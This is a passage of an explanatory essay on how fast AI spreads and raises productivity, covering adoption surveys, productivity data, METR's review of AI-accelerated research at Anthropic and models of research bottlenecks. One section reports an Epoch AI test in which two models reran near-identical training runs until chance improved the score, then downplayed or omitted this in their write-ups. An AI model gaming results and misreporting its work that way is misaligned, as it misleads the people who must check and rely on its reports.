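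An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month worth testing and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two. AI then doubles the ideas to twenty and frees enough time to test ten. The laboratory runs 25% more experiments, but its backlog now grows by ten a month. A longer backlog isn't always bad, since the best ten of twenty ideas may be worth more than eight of the original ten. But to go much faster, the laboratory would need complementary investments, such as more equipment, more technicians or automated experiments. Codreanu and colleagues also conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and Google sells AI tools.

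### How long earlier technologies took

The US Census Bureau's historical statistics and household surveys show how long four earlier technologies took to reach half of American homes.

| Technology | Introduced | An early figure | Half of homes | Years to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35% in 1920 | 1946 | 70 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 8% in 1907 | about 1925 | 43 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 8% in 1984 | 2000 | 25 |
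| Internet | 1991 | 18% in 1997 | 2001 | 10 |

The starting dates are debatable. The personal computer took 19 years if we count from IBM's 1981 model, and the internet took 32 if we count from the first network link in 1969 instead of the World Wide Web. Adoption also wasn't always steady. During the Depression, the share of homes with a telephone fell from about 42% in 1929 to 31% in 1933 as families gave up their phones to save money.

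Much of the difference in speed comes from how much infrastructure had to be built first. In 1930 about 85% of American homes in towns and villages had electricity, but only 10% of farms did, mostly because power lines didn't reach the rest. Most early home internet users connected over existing telephone lines, which had taken most of a century to install.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies and 166 countries over two centuries. Records seldom show when a country began to use a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later usage figures. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so the bend in a country's curve indicates how long ago the country began using the technology.

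The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 45 years, and it shrank by roughly four years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Some of this decline is an artefact, because the data ended in 2003 and an invention from the 1980s could not yet have shown a lag of 45 years. But the lags were already shortening long before computers, so the trend does not depend on recent inventions alone.

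Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. AI may be following the same pattern. Chatbots became available in most countries within months of their launch, but Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 25% of working-age people in the richer Global North used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the Global South.

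### How many people and firms use AI

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports quarterly results from a survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. The share who used generative AI was 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. It passed 50% in the spring of 2025, about two and a half years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and reached 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

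Comparing AI's two and a half years with electricity's 43 exaggerates how much faster AI has spread, because the electricity figure counts homes whose owners had paid for wiring, while the AI figure includes people who occasionally ask a free chatbot for a recipe. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on the same survey, offers a fairer comparison with personal computers at work. AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took.

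The survey also shows that the spread of AI has slowed. AI reached 44.6% of adults within 21 months of ChatGPT's launch, an average gain of about 25 percentage points a year. Since then it has gained about ten points a year, which is still more than twice as fast as electricity spread through American homes in the early 1920s. Adoption therefore seems to have passed its inflection point, even though METR's time horizons have been growing faster than before.

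Surveys of firms produce much lower figures. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American firms used AI, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figures are lower partly because most firms are tiny. Using a special round of the same survey, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. By August 2026, 38.8% of the largest firms and 20.8% of the smallest used AI, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Use Is Surging At Big Companies While Smaller Businesses Hold Back* (2026). Employees may also use chatbots without the knowledge of the person who answers the survey.

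The wording of the survey question also affects measured adoption. Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the Census figure grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the bureau changed its method. The bureau had been asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and then began asking whether they used it in any business function, so figures from before and after the change do not form a single series.

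The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a far higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product by September 2026. The data come from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, and cover only its own customers, who are probably quicker than most businesses to buy software. Current figures therefore differ enough to support opposite claims about whether American businesses have embraced AI or ignored it.

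### How much they use it

Workers who use AI mostly use it for a small part of the week. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses data from Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. AI assisted with 6.3% of all working hours, up from 4.1%, and workers estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6% in early 2025.

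Over a 40-hour week, a 2.2% time saving is 53 minutes for the average worker. Since only 39.2% had used AI that week, each user saved about two and a quarter hours, a third of what the scientists reported. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, when asked a similar question, 31% of the previous week's users thought AI had saved them one to two hours, and a quarter thought it had saved them less than one. Of all those who used AI at work, only 24% had used it every day that week, and 30% had not used it that week.

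Use may have dipped over the summer. Between May and August 2026, the share of adults using AI in the Harvard tracker fell from 61.8% to 60.8%, the share of workers using it fell from about 45% to 40.5%, and the share of hours spent using it fell from 6.3% to 5.3%. The fall among workers looks too large to be sampling error alone. Holidays may have contributed, and reported time savings also slipped in the summer of 2025 before rising again, so one weak quarter is poor evidence of a plateau.

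In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to a government database, and asked which ones they performed and which of those they used AI for. They call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but no task has an AI adoption rate above 70% among the workers who perform it.

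The St. Louis Fed's column *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) lists some of the highest and lowest rates of AI use. About 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI, compared with 5% of animal caretakers. Among people who prepare research reports, 61% use AI to do so, while none of those who drive trucks or present menus to customers use it for those tasks.

Technical suitability explains only some of the differences in AI use between occupations. Researchers have scored occupations by how much of the work AI could help with, and these scores account for 5% to 53% of the differences, depending on which score is used. The predicted share of medical secretaries using AI was 61%, but only 16.8% do, perhaps because they handle private records and errors can have serious consequences. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about twice the predicted share. Bick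 and colleagues suspect that workers experiment more when they are free to decide how to do their jobs.

Nobody has comparable statistics on reorganisation, and nobody counted how many factories in the 1910s gave each machine its own motor. The nearest substitute is a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, described in WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026). Half of them used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 13% used it daily. Of the employees in organisations that had adopted AI, 27% thought their workplace had changed, which could mean anything from a new team structure to a minor software update.

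### Productivity and jobs in 2026

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026). The actual rise during the quarter was about 0.9%, which would add up to 3.6% if it continued for a year. In manufacturing, the annual rate was only 0.3%. These numbers may change, because statisticians later revised their estimate of economic growth in the quarter up to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

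Growth over a full year is less erratic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports the rise for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gives typical growth since the early 2000s as 1% to 1.5%, and growth in 2024 as 2.7%. The latest rise is therefore well above the typical rate but below that of 2024, when fewer people used AI and the models were much weaker.

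Workers' reports of time saved allow a rough estimate of AI's share of productivity growth. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, workers saved 1.75% of their hours in the third quarter of 2025. A year later the tracker's figure was 2.1%. If workers had turned every saved minute into extra output, this increase would have added about 0.35 percentage points to productivity, or a sixth of the year's growth. The true contribution could be lower, because workers probably spent some of those minutes on other things, or higher, because the estimate leaves out better work, new products and anything that AI agents did without saving an employee time.

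Economists who start from the national statistics also credit AI with only a small share of the productivity pickup so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), US Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, though they expect large and lasting effects later. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour. Heavier use can raise output per hour without any new method, as when waiters serve more tables on a busy night.

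If AI were already important, industries that use more of it should have had larger productivity gains. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that they did, but AI use explained little of the change in where growth came from, and a small group of industries accounted for most of the gains. Syverson (2026) compared industries' AI use in 2025 with the rise in their contributions to productivity growth and found a positive relationship, but could not clearly rule out chance. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) also reports a positive result in its baseline model, although it estimates AI's effect indirectly because the national accounts have no entry for AI. Even a strong relationship would not show whether AI made those industries productive or whether productive, well-run industries adopted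 AI first.

Companies' spending on AI has a clearer effect on the economy than the use of AI does. Building a data centre adds to a country's output while construction lasts, whether or not the AI inside proves useful. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data centres raised American output by about 0.3%. The figure is modest because most of the equipment is imported. He estimates that the accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to 0.6%. He also sees signs that AI has raised productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

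The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon $400 that productivity will grow quickly this decade. Brynjolfsson could win even if AI isn't the reason, because growth from before 2023 counts towards the result.

Employment data are also inconclusive. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and people in a few narrow occupations. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Highfill and Samuels, by contrast, associate AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of AI use to official records of pay and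 hours in 11 occupations, and found no significant effect on either.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide which jobs are exposed to AI. Several studies rely on logs of conversations with chatbots, but the logs seldom include the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues point out that OpenAI's classification puts more than 15% of chats under editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task lists include it. Lawyers polishing contracts and scientists polishing papers are counted with editors, so a study using such data would exaggerate how exposed editors are. The boom could also hide jobs lost to AI elsewhere, since Furman estimates that it lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

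### Whether easy access shortens the slow stage

AI has avoided much of what slowed the spread of electricity. Factory owners in the 1890s had to wait for cheap power and a regional grid, whereas AI arrived over existing networks and on devices people already owned. It also takes instructions in plain language. TechSpot, reporting on Gallup's figures for late 2025, observed that almost any employee with a browser can now do tasks that used to need programming skill or expensive software. The price of a given quality of AI has also been falling.

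A forecast that AI will face the same forty-year delay as electricity therefore includes time for obstacles that AI doesn't face. Firms also have less to scrap than mill owners did, because they replace much of their software and office equipment within a few years.

Use may also deepen with practice. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs led them to AI were more likely to use it at home. They suggest that most of the effort of learning to use AI comes at the start, so someone who has learned to draft reports with it can try using it to plan a budget with little extra effort. If so, today's wide but shallow use is an early stage, and people should keep using AI more intensively even after the share who use it levels off. But early adopters may use AI for more tasks because they were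 keener to begin with, in which case later adopters will not follow the same path.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity but warn that economies have taken a long time to integrate revolutionary technologies in the past. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that gains on single tasks do not automatically become gains for a firm, and that complementary investments matter enormously. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) also says that AI needs time and such investments, but that AI's effect on productivity this decade could be quite large.

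The example of medical secretaries supports the view that AI will spread more slowly. They have computers and can type a question as easily as anyone else, so lack of access isn't what limits their use of AI. A better model would not by itself change the rules on patient records or settle who is responsible for a mistake. In software development, the work is already digital and programs can test much of it, so a firm may need to change far less. The slow stage of adoption could therefore be short in some occupations and last for decades in others.

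If firms are reorganising work around AI, the time people save per hour of use should rise. It should also rise as the models improve. In late 2024, AI assisted with about 4.1% of working hours and, on Bick and colleagues' figures, saved 1.4%, or about 21 minutes per hour of use. The saving was still 21 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, and the tracker's August figures imply 24. It changed little even though METR's longest measured time horizon grew more than eightfold between o3 in April 2025 and the early Claude Mythos Preview it tested in March 2026.

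The survey may miss some of the improvement. Its highest answer is "more than four hours" a week, so a worker whose savings rose from five hours to fifteen would tick the same box both times. New users may also get less out of AI, which would pull the average down. But most users report saving well under four hours, and much better models have not yet saved them much more time per hour of use.

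## One-time gains, continuing gains and gains in research itself

AI could eventually save every worker several hours a week yet speed up economic growth for only a couple of decades. Under premise 4, a technology adds to growth only while it is spreading, until the market is saturated. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this will happen to generative AI by comparing it with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope.

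Light bulbs raised output because people could see their work better and had fewer accidents. Nearly every job needs light, so the gain was widespread, but each workplace could make it only once. Economists call this a level effect. Suppose bulbs raise output per hour by 10% over 20 years. Since $1.1^{1/20} \approx 1.0048$, they add about half a percentage point to growth each year. If output per hour would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year, it grows by about 2% for 20 years and then by 1.5% again, staying 10% higher than it would have been without bulbs.

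A growth effect raises the growth rate itself. If the extra half point lasted for a century, output per hour would end up 61% higher instead of 10%. The two cases look identical for the first 20 years, so even a clear AI boom in the productivity statistics would not show which kind of effect caused it.

Baily and colleagues explain the dynamo's longer effect as a series of overlapping "light bulb" effects. Motors replaced shafts and belts, factories changed their layout, and other firms later used electricity to melt scrap steel and make computer chips. Suppose a new 10% gain begins every ten years and takes 20 years to spread. From the tenth year on, two gains are under way at once, and together they add almost one percentage point a year to growth. Twenty years after the last gain begins, growth is back to 1.5%. If each gain is half as large as the one before, together they never raise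 output by more than about 21%. Premise 4 therefore holds for each use of electricity, but it did not hold for electricity as a whole while people kept finding important new uses.

Lamps also kept improving long after every home had them, yet this did little for growth. In 1900, light took 2% of an average British income, so halving its price would have saved people 1% of their income. By 2000, the same fall in price would have saved only 0.1%. The same could happen with AI. The less people spend on it, the less they gain from a further fall in price, unless they find enough new uses for it.

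### Whether generative AI resembles the dynamo

Baily and colleagues used evidence up to mid-2025 to assess whether generative AI meets the three criteria for a general-purpose technology. Adoption was uneven. Surveys published by GitHub and Adobe, which sell AI tools, found that 92% of American programmers and 69% of graphic designers and illustrators used AI in 2023, but only 1% to 4% of job advertisements were related to AI.

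The inventions that followed generative AI included assistants built into office software and interfaces that let AI control robots. Some examples are older. In 2017, the bank JP Morgan Chase reported saving 360,000 hours of work by lawyers and loan officers with software that reviews contracts.

Baily and colleagues test for continuing improvement more strictly than most AI benchmarks do. They count only improvements that get more from the same spending. If a model is better only because its developer spent more on training it, the extra output may be worth no more than the extra cost. Generative AI passed because better algorithms had halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months up to 2024. Part of the growth in METR's time horizons would fail the test, since developers were also using more computing power each year.

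Premise 1 therefore looks sound, although the evidence that AI leads firms to reorganise is weaker. Baily and colleagues cite Timothy Bresnahan's observation that firms adopted earlier kinds of AI mainly where they had to change little else. Companies such as Amazon, which had been digital from the start, could replace older software with AI, which is more like attaching a motor to a factory's old line shafts than rebuilding the factory.

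Their main caution is that generative AI must first make up for the fading gains from earlier technologies. Suppose output per hour is growing by 1.5% a year, and half a percentage point of this comes from computers, the internet and older forms of AI, whose effects are running out. If generative AI adds half a point, growth stays at 1.5% and generative AI appears to have done nothing. To raise growth to 2%, it would have to add a full point.

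### How much harder each advance gets

The compound microscope let researchers see cells and bacteria, which made many later discoveries possible. Baily and colleagues class it as an invention of a method of invention, and expect such tools to raise growth for longer because they lower the cost of research. They find that generative AI also belongs in this class, since it helps researchers observe, analyse, communicate and organise. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have since made that case much stronger, at least for mathematics.

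How long a better research tool raises growth depends on whether new ideas get harder to find. Economists often write this as

$$\dot Z = \zeta\, E\, Z^{\phi}$$

Here $Z$ is whatever researchers are trying to improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and $\dot Z$ is how much it improves per year. $E$ is research effort, $\zeta$ is how productive that effort is, and $\phi$ determines how past progress affects further progress. Dividing by $Z$ and writing $\beta$ for $1-\phi$ gives the percentage growth rate:

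$$g = \frac{\zeta E}{Z^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep $Z$ growing by the same percentage every year. If $\beta$ is positive, their percentage gain shrinks each year, and keeping it steady requires ever more research effort.

Computer chips are the best-known case. Under the usual version of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors doubled between 21 and 22 times over that period, so each doubling needed about 14% more effort than the one before, which makes $\beta$ about 0.2.

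Computers were helping to design chips throughout those decades. Bloom and colleagues measured effort as research spending adjusted for wages, so companies needed the 18-fold rise even with better design tools. Better chips improved the tools, which helped engineers make better chips, but this loop was too weak to keep up the pace without a growing research effort. The tools left many tasks to people, however, and AI might take over more of them.

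For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues put $\beta$ at about 3, which weakens the case that a microscope's benefits last. If a new tool doubles the productivity of all research once, growth doubles at first, but researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner. Growth returns to its old rate once $Z^{\beta}$ is twice what it would otherwise have been. With $\beta = 3$, output per hour is then 26% higher than it would have been ($2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$). With the $\beta$ of 0.2 for chips, the number of transistors would end up 32 times higher. Both are level effects, although the second is much larger. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise expects a surge in AI capability to speed up progress more at first than in the long run wherever $\beta$ is positive.

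A tool that keeps improving can have a lasting effect, and AI may be able to improve itself. An electric lamp let an engineer work late but couldn't design a better lamp. If the first doubling of AI capability takes a year and each doubling makes the next one twice as hard, the pace of later doublings depends on how much each one adds to research effort.

| Research effort after each doubling | Months for successive doublings | Progress |
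|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 16, 21, 28 | slows down |
| 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | holds steady |
| 3 times as much | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | speeds up |

In the notation above, if effort grows in proportion to $Z^s$, progress speeds up when $s$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down when it is smaller. The bottom row could not continue indefinitely, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into three years. People who expect AI research to take off therefore have to show that AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder, and can keep doing so long enough to matter.

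### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on this comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free for the work. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

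Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

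The choice of baseline could make the estimate too low or too high. Progress across the industry had already sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, so METR was comparing the past year with a period of fast progress. But Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

It also matters whether Anthropic's models made one jump (a level effect) or began to improve faster (a growth effect). Mowshowitz notes that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Including Anthropic's unreleased internal models makes a lasting change look more likely and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

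METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. If that is right, AI on its own would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, but it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas.

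Outsiders can't check this attribution because of the redactions. Anthropic justified them to METR by saying the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The published scores support some acceleration, but believing that AI is now its main cause depends largely on trusting METR's judgment.

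Anthropic made its own announcement on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its share sale. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research achieves in one year what would have taken two at the earlier rate. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy also counts expected progress. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, so its announcement adds little evidence to METR's.

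The threshold may have been close for some time. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that the acceleration was less than twofold, and METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

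### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Developers improve models by training them with more computing power and by finding better methods. Since Anthropic's computing power grew no faster than before, all the extra progress had to come from better methods. If half of the earlier progress came from each source, methods would now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

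Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. Economists call this kind of formula a Cobb–Douglas function. Without extra computing power, researchers would have to do four times as much work to double the rate of progress and nine times as much to triple it. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, but she considers this figure very uncertain.

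Cotra compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. She expects AI to speed researchers up even more as it improves. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation is superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

Her estimate of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal emoji polls in October, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People often misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In an early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR (2026) reports that they took 19% longer with it, with an interval of 2% to 39%. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but its later experiment could not show by how much. METR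 had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

Anthropic's output of code gives a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa (2026) used several economic models to estimate how much research work had sped up, and all of them gave a factor of more than two. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which might overstate the speed-up if AI writes longer programs for the same job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The increase in code is evidence of a large speed-up, but it isn't enough to confirm a tenfold one.

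### What slow tasks do to fast research

Jones treats research as a collection of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. Progress depends on the output $r(j)$ of every task $j$:

$$\dot Z = \zeta\, Z^{\phi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\, dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

The bracket is a kind of average, and $\theta$ determines how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest. At $\theta = 1$ it is an ordinary average, so one excellent input can make up for several poor ones. At $\theta = -1$ it is the harmonic average, which describes a job whose tasks are done one after another, so that the total time is the sum of the task times. Jones cites a study of hundreds of research fields that found a typical value of about −1. However, that study compared teams of people, and AI might not combine with people in the same way.

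Suppose $\theta$ is −1 and a laboratory spends a third of its budget on equipment, materials and other non-labour inputs. If AI made all the tasks behind that third infinitely productive, the remaining tasks would take two thirds of the original total time, so research would go 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also move the money it saved to the remaining tasks and make them 1.5 times as fast. Together, these changes would make research $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ times as fast. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest needed microscopes or particle accelerators, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

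AI has a far larger effect once it also takes over tasks that people do now. The table gives the upper limits in Jones's model if AI is infinitely good at every task that it or another machine performs.

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

AI would therefore have to take over slightly more than half of what researchers do to make progress ten times as fast, however capable it was. A huge improvement in one task can have little effect on overall progress. Jones says it would take him a lifetime to invert by hand a matrix that his computer inverts in a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that much.

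METR's estimate provides a test of how strong these bottlenecks are in AI research. The next table keeps Cotra's assumption that better methods supplied half of the earlier progress. It also keeps the assumption that researchers' work and experiments started out equally important, and assumes that computing power grows at its old rate. The middle column uses Cotra's square-root rule, while the right-hand column assumes that researchers' work and experiments happen one after the other, as at $\theta = -1$.

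| Speed-up of researchers' work | Overall progress, square-root rule | Overall progress, one task after another |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1.5 times |

If faster researchers really have doubled the overall pace of progress, the right-hand column must be wrong, because its values never exceed 1.5. But METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3, and its estimate with other companies' models was 1.4, the same figure the right-hand column gives for the 12-fold speed-up that staff reported. The strongest version of the bottleneck argument is therefore consistent with the low end of METR's range but not the high end. Neither column accounts for ideas having become harder to find, so researchers would need a somewhat larger speed-up to reach the same figures.

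Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the reported doubling and concludes that it rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists defend. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, and considers this the most plausible bottleneck argument. He also suggests that some of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Some methods may work only in very large training runs, so researchers can't discover them until they have more computing power. He raises his estimate of the chance that AI progress will feed on itself, but remains unsure whether it will.

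*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This gives a sceptic only limited reassurance, because Anthropic redacted the details and, in Jones's model, a bottleneck can be hard to notice until the other tasks have become fast. For example, researchers won't notice a two-day wait for computers if each experiment takes a month to prepare, but they will once preparation takes an hour.

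### A test of original research

How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on whether it can take over choosing and developing ideas, as well as coding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a good existing method to beat. For comparison, Epoch AI used a method people had recently published that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

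OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the published method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for chance improvements and for the slower training that Sol's method caused. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its notes as fishing for better results but barely mentioned it in its write-up, and Sol left it out. Someone would therefore have to check all their work, which would use up part of the time that AI saves.

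Newer models, which had probably seen the published paper during training, also fell short. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Carrying out a good idea was therefore part of the difficulty, along with having one.

Journals and conferences publish the ideas that worked, so most human researchers with the same budget would probably also fail to match a successful new method. Epoch AI did not give the task to people, and it tested only one method, so its result does not show that the models are much worse than human researchers at this task. The result fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. AI can speed up the work of the people who choose the experiments without being able to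 replace them.

Cotra's extrapolation is therefore missing a step. Under her square-root rule, AI can keep speeding up progress by making researchers ever faster, but under Jones's model it has to take over more of their tasks. The Epoch AI test is evidence that the models it used could not yet take over invention. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are improving quickly, and Epoch AI judges that they already do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

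### Research outside AI

Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the effect on economic growth lasts only if research in other fields speeds up too. Jones expects large differences between fields. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so a capable enough AI could speed up progress enormously. In particle physics and drug development, researchers also have to run experiments, which take time and equipment.

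Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in clinical trials. If AI eliminated the other four years, patients would get the drug after six years instead of ten. A company could run more trials at once, but it would need more patients and money.

Another way to get more out of a slow task is to choose better candidates for it. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI chose candidates well enough that only seven in ten failed, the same trials would produce three times as many drugs without going any faster. The slow stage would still limit research, but society's gains from it would depend on the quality of the ideas researchers tested.

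## Invisible infrastructure and metered utilities

Premise 5 claims both that people will stop noticing AI and that suppliers will sell it by the unit as a standardised service. Either could come true without the other. Petrol stations sell a standardised fuel by the litre, yet its price is often in the news. Few drivers think about their brakes, although nobody sells braking by the unit. Even if both claims came true, AI could keep improving for decades.

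### Technologies that people stop noticing

In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, the computer scientist Mark Weiser (1991) wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". He gave a psychological explanation, that people stop being aware of anything they have learned well enough, as when they take in a street sign without deciding to read it. Electric motors were one of his examples. The manual for a typical car then listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids (coils that move a part when a current flows), and drivers had no reason to notice when they used one.

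Weiser wanted computers to disappear in the same way, but only some of them have. People rarely think about the processor in a thermostat, but they look at their phones throughout the day. AI will probably also disappear in some uses and not in others. A photographer can ignore the AI that sets a camera's exposure, but someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice has to read the answer and decide whether to trust it.

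Infrastructure can also become visible again when it breaks, as in a power cut. This is one of eight features of infrastructure listed by Star and Ruhleder (1996) in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, a study of a software system for about 1,400 biologists who worked on the same species of worm. They also argue that whether something counts as infrastructure depends on who is using it. For example, the water supply is infrastructure to a cook, who takes it for granted, but not to the plumber who works on it. *Now You See It* (2021) questions how much breakdowns reveal and stresses the constant maintenance and repair that keep such systems going.

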